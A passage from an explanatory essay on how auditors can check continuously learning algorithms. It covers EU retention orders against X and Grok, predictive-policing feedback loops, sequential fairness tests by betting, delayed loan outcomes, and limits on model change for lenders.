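The order therefore didn't cover changes before 17 January. For those, the Commission depended on its request for documentation and on whatever X had chosen to keep. How much of a learning model the order covered is also unclear. An engineer's memo about giving replies more weight is a document about the design. A parameter that changes overnight because users clicked on different posts also affects how the algorithm functions, but X could have argued that the algorithm was just working as designed. The published terms don't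 mention copies of the model or logs of what each user saw.

The Commission could learn from the documents alone who changed the ranking and what reasons they gave. To determine which posts a particular user would have seen before and after a change, it would need the parameters from both dates, and X's published code omits values it would need. An order for that purpose could require a daily copy of the model, the changes made between copies, and the posts, inputs and scores for a random sample of users. Sampling works because the auditor can replay each sampled ranking with the saved parameters. If X kept only an ordered log of events, it would have to keep the whole log, since the auditor would need every update to recalculate the model.

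In January 2026 the Commission extended the order to X's chatbot, Grok, after users spread sexualised images of women and children on the platform. X must keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. "Data" is broader than the 2025 wording and could include copies of the model.

Later that month the European Commission opened a new investigation into Grok and widened its older one into X's recommender systems (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The widened investigation also covers X's switch to a Grok-based recommender, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. To measure the effect of that switch, the Commission would have to run both recommenders on the same users and posts,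 which is possible only if X kept a working copy of the old one.

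## Whether past checks hold for a system that keeps learning

An auditor who replays all of yesterday's loan decisions can see exactly how the model treated yesterday's applicants. But if the model learned from new outcomes overnight, its parameters have changed, and the replay doesn't show how it treats today's applicants. Test results for a locked model remain useful as long as similar people apply, but if the model keeps learning, they are useful later only when something limits how much learning can change it.

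### Sixteen models in one test

Suppose the lender approves 50% of men and 45% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there were none, an auditor needs this many decisions for each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the lender makes 200 decisions an hour, half of them about women, the auditor needs about 16 hours of data. A model that updates every hour will have changed about 16 times by then.

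The auditor has therefore measured an average over about 16 models. A five-point gap could mean that all of them slightly disadvantaged women, or that four had a 20-point gap and the other twelve had none. If eight models favoured men by ten points and eight favoured women by ten, the auditor would find no gap. She could test each hour separately, but with 100 decisions per group she could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

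An auditor with saved copies of the model can run each hour's copy on the same few thousand stored applications and compare approval rates within minutes, without waiting for new applicants. Small samples are therefore mostly a problem for outsiders who see only live decisions. But the auditor has no copy of the model the lender will use tomorrow, and next month's applicants may differ from the stored ones.

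### Decisions that shape the next lesson

Tomorrow's model also depends on today's decisions. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime, but police have recorded 11 incidents in North and 10 in South. Every morning, software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol records one more there. After 100 days, North has 111 recorded incidents and South still has 10, so North looks about eleven times as dangerous because the patrol never went to South.

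An auditor who replayed all 100 days would find that the software followed its rule every morning and that every recorded incident was real, even though the software has learned something false about the districts.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a milder rule in which a district's chance of a patrol equals its share of recorded incidents. They modelled the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. The officer draws a ball to choose a district, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if she finds a crime there.

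They showed that when crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. With 11 and 10 incidents, North's share follows a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 10. It has a 95% chance of ending up between about 32% and 73%, although the correct share is half. Unequal rates make the result worse. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols.

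Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. Patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the busier district. When the model learned only from incidents that patrols discovered, it ended up sending all of them there. Incidents that residents report don't depend on where patrols go, so adding them with equal weight made the error smaller. (For these two districts, the formula in the paper gives a share of about 60%.)

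Their correction discards records in proportion to the patrols a district receives. If North gets 90% of patrols, the software ignores 90% of the incidents that patrols discover there, and if South gets 10%, it ignores 10%. If crime is equal and patrols discover 90 incidents in North and 10 in South, the software keeps 9 from each. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system, the corrected predictions still fluctuated, but around the right shares.

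The correction wouldn't help in the example with 111 and 10 incidents, because South gets no patrols and so has no new incidents to count. The correction works only if every district has some chance of a patrol and that chance is logged. The proof also assumes that patrols find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say that their solution might fail in that case.

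A lender has the same problem with applicants it refuses, since it never learns whether they would have repaid. It approves a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, which provides some of the missing data, as patrols in South do. In training, the lender can count each of these borrowers 50 times, to represent that borrower and the 49 similar applicants who got no loan. If the model also learns from officers' overrides, the officers' habits enter the loop too.

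The feedback loop can also involve the applicants' finances. Kroll considers a lender that raises its scores for a minority group it has underrated. If its model can't distinguish the creditworthy members of the group from the rest, the extra loans may go to people who can't repay them. Defaults in the group then rise, and so does the burden on the community.

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market or into use. Providers must develop these systems in a way that eliminates, or reduces as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations (feedback loops). They must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. These duties take effect on the same dates as the logging duties.

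The article does not specify how to measure a feedback loop or how large one may be, so an auditor has to decide what evidence to ask for. The most useful evidence would be the share of training cases that came from random approvals and the weights the lender gave them. It is also unclear whether a model the lender retrains every January "continues to learn" in the Act's sense, although its refusals shape its training data in the same way.

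### Monitoring that allows constant checking

One test doesn't show how later models will behave, so an auditor may want to test continuously. But repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If she runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each of 20 separate days, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20). *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors that are probably right at any given step from monitors that are probably right at all steps of a run. The difference is easy to overlook. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) withdraws results from an earlier version, which had treated a guarantee for each separate window of data as a guarantee for the whole period.

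Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid the problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. In each round she observes the decision on one man and one woman, and her wealth K changes like this:

new K = K × (1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result))

A result is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The auditor has to set the stake λ before the decisions are known, using only earlier rounds. With a stake of 0.1, her wealth grows by 10% when the man gets a loan and the woman doesn't, and shrinks by 10% in the opposite case. If both get the same result, her wealth stays the same. A negative stake is a bet that women are approved more often.

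The auditor raises the alarm when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is $20 for an error rate α of 5%. If the lender approves men and women at the same rate, every bet is fair and her wealth averages $1 however long she plays. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, she could average more than $1 by stopping there. This limit on false alarms holds for the whole audit, so she can check her wealth after every decision and stop whenever she likes.

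With approval rates of 50% and 45%, the best constant stake is 0.1, and the auditor's wealth reaches $20 after roughly 1,200 pairs, or 12 hours. With rates of 50% and 30% and the best stake for that gap, she needs about 75 pairs, which takes less than an hour. The real method takes longer because it has to estimate the best stake as results come in. But the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the gap in advance, and the method detects a large gap much sooner than a small one.

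Chugg and colleagues used credit, census and insurance data to compare a betting-based test with a conventional test repeated on each new batch of data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the conventional test was faster in only a few cases, and in those cases its false-alarm rate was above 50%. With the correction, it was generally slower than the betting-based test.

The false-alarm guarantee also holds when the model changes, provided the two groups' approval rates stay equal throughout. The detection guarantee is weaker, because the alarm is certain to sound eventually only if a gap opens and then stays above some minimum size. A model that updates every hour could disadvantage women for one afternoon and recover by evening without setting off the alarm.

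Starting a new test at regular intervals makes short-lived changes easier to catch but weakens the protection against false alarms. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) starts a new test each month to monitor mortgage models. With a 5% error level, this guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. If the lender restarted every hour and wanted false alarms to be at least a year apart on average, it would have to raise the threshold from $20 to $8,760, one dollar for each hour in a year. Finding the five-point gap could then take about 36 hours instead of 12.

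Few lenders have exactly equal approval rates, so a long enough test will flag even a trivial gap. Chugg and colleagues also give a version that tolerates gaps up to a chosen size, but it needs far more data when the true gap is close to that limit. If the limit is five points and the true gap is seven, the test takes at least 12 times as long as it would with no tolerance, because the wait depends on the two-point difference.

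Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) found the same difficulty in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. Their test can stop with a finding of either compliance or violation, but it often remained inconclusive for models near the limit. They don't claim an exact error guarantee for its stopping points. They also assume that the model stays fixed, so a finding of compliance for a system that learns hourly would describe models that the lender had already replaced.

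### Outcomes that arrive months later

The betting test above needs only the lender's decisions, which are available at once. But the auditor needs to know who defaulted to check whether the model is still accurate, or whether it wrongly refuses more women who would have repaid. If that information takes six months to arrive, a model that updates every hour will have changed nearly 4,400 times since it scored the borrower.

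In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls this wait the "blind period". He simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions and looked for trouble using indirect signs, such as shifts in the inputs and scores. These signs revealed every simulated change in the inputs, but not changes in the link between inputs and fraud that left the inputs looking the same. No method could have detected those changes without outcomes.

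That could easily happen to the lender. If a large local employer announces that it will close next spring, people may apply with the same incomes, debts and missed payments as before. Their risk of default has gone up, but their applications don't show it.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a monitor that uses outcomes. It was meant to sound an alarm when a mental-health model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell by more than 5%. The alarm lagged by several steps when outcomes arrived a week late, and never sounded when they arrived a month late. A month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, so the monitor had almost no time to react, but a model that changes every hour poses the same difficulty.

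Until the outcomes arrive, the auditor can estimate them from the model's own predictions. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proposes counting each pending case according to its predicted probabilities. If 1,000 new loans each have a predicted default probability of 10%, the auditor would provisionally count 100 defaults. If a recession has raised the true rate to 20%, that estimate is 100 defaults too low. The method is therefore least reliable when conditions have changed, which is when the auditor most needs it. In tests on real data, it recovered some performance measures in some settings and others only partly.

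Betting tests can also use outcomes that arrive late. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that tests of this kind remain valid if they count only outcomes that have arrived, and if the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Loans don't meet the second condition, because a borrower can default in the third month, but the lender can't confirm full repayment of a one-year loan until the twelfth. The first outcomes to arrive are therefore all defaults. The lender can fix this by recording whether each borrower defaulted within six months, and counting each borrower only after the six months are over.

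Even complete outcome data can be hard to interpret. When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers refinance and repay early, so a model that predicts early repayment seems to fail even if it still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu kept the link between scores and repayment fixed in a simulation based on real mortgages. The simulation still reproduced 78% (margin of error 57% to 100%) of the month-to-month variation in a common accuracy measure for a regularly retrained model from 2004 to 2015. An auditor who reacted to every fall in that measure would often investigate a model that hadn't got worse.

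A monitor that does not respond to such swings can be very slow. In another of Xu's simulations, the link between scores and outcomes weakened by nearly half over a year. A monitor designed to respond only to that link took a median of 45 months to detect the change. A faster monitor took 16 months but also raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the overall level of repayments had shifted substantially.

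### Auditing the rules of learning

An auditor who can't keep up with the changing parameters could examine what stays fixed. For the loan model, this includes the outcome it predicts, the inputs it may use, the formula for updating the model, the rule for random approvals, and any limits on how much the model can change. An approved change plan for versioned updates works similarly.

The table shows what each part could guarantee if the lender built the software to enforce it.

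| Fixed part | What it can guarantee | What depends on future data |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | every update aims to predict default | how well the model predicts it |
| Update rule | the same outcomes in the same order give the same model | which model results |
| Permitted inputs | sex never enters the calculation | whether other inputs stand in for sex |
| Exploration rule | anyone the model would refuse has a 2% chance of a loan | how many of those borrowers repay |
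| Limit on change | no score moves more than a set distance | whether the scores remain accurate |

The guarantees in the middle column are invariants, so a reviewer can sometimes prove them from the code.

A lender could follow its announced update formula exactly while its model learned from skewed data to refuse more women. An auditor who confirmed that the lender had followed the formula would still have to measure the refusals.

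A limit on change comes closest to a guarantee about fairness, but an hourly limit can still allow large changes over time. If the lender allows no applicant's score to move by more than 0.1 percentage points an hour, a score could still move by 2.4 points in a day and about 17 in a week. An applicant whom the lender would have approved on Monday with a score of 15% could be above the 20% threshold by Wednesday evening.

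The lender could instead keep every score within one point of the score from an audited reference model. If the learning model gives someone 23% and the reference model gives 20.5%, the software would use 21.5%. Only applicants with reference scores between 19% and 21% could then get a different recommendation. Suppose 2% of women have reference scores between 19% and 20%, and 2% of men have reference scores between 20% and 21%. In the worst case, the lender would refuse all those women and approve all those men, so the gap in approval rates would grow by at most four points.

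This calculation holds whatever the model learns, but it depends on who applies. If more women with scores just below 20% apply, the possible increase grows. The lender can keep the figure current by running the reference model on every new applicant and counting those near the threshold. Unlike Ajarra and Basu's method, this limit works for any family of models.

The limit also prevents useful learning. If a recession doubles an applicant's true risk from 15% to 30%, the score can rise only to 16%. The lender would have to audit a new reference model before the score could reflect the higher risk.

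### Freezing, slowing down and comparing

The simplest way to keep a test valid is to freeze the model. This also stops the model from learning from its own refusals, although those refusals still affect the data used to train its replacement. The downside of freezing depends on how quickly conditions change, and Xu's study measured it for mortgages.

Xu used records of 1.3 million American home loans to predict which borrowers would repay early. Xu retrained one model every January on the previous ten years of data and left others unchanged after a given year. Xu then measured how well differences in predicted odds matched real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Over 2004 to 2015, the retrained model scored 0.875 and a model frozen in 2003 scored 0.710. When the retrained model gave one borrower four times the odds of another, the real ratio was about 3.4. For the frozen model,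 it was about 2.7.

For a model frozen in 2015, a monitor that started in January 2016 signalled a decline in April 2018. A separate alarm, for falling below the minimum that Xu had set in advance, never sounded. Freezing therefore made the predictions worse over years rather than hours. In January 2018, an alarm for the overall level of early repayment sounded for both the frozen model and the one retrained yearly, so retraining didn't solve everything. These results concern early repayment in one country, and default could respond to a recession much faster.

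As a compromise, the lender could update the model less often. With daily updates, it makes about 2,400 decisions per group with each model, enough to detect a gap of about four points. But the test for a five-point gap takes 16 of the 24 hours, so most applicants will have their decisions before the auditor has a result. With weekly updates, she would have the result on the first day and could act on it for the other six.

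A lender would probably lose very little by updating its model less often. ByteDance lost only a little accuracy on advertising data when it updated its model every five hours instead of every half hour, even though clicks arrive within minutes. A lender learns of defaults months after making the loans, so waiting until the weekend to train on them should make even less difference. Constant updates are easier to justify for a recommender that has to respond to breaking news.

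A lender that wants its model to keep learning can run a frozen comparison model alongside it, scoring the same applicants without using those scores in decisions. Suppose the live model's approval rate for women falls from 45% to 40%. If the comparison model's rate falls by the same amount, the change probably came from the applicants. If the comparison model still approves 45% of women, the live model's learning caused the drop. The lender can make this comparison with little computing and without waiting to see which borrowers default.

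As with versioned updates, the comparison has to cover each group. *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) compares an existing model with a challenger on census data, using a method that allows the results to be checked repeatedly. The challenger was significantly more accurate overall, but the results couldn't rule out that its accuracy for women was up to 4% lower than the existing model's.

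Comparing accuracy is harder for loans, because when the live model refuses applicants whom the comparison model would have approved, the lender can't learn which model was right about them, except for the 2% approved at random. The comparison model can also take over if an alarm sounds, which gives the lender time to investigate. The comparison model may be out of date by then, so the lender has to keep checking its accuracy too.
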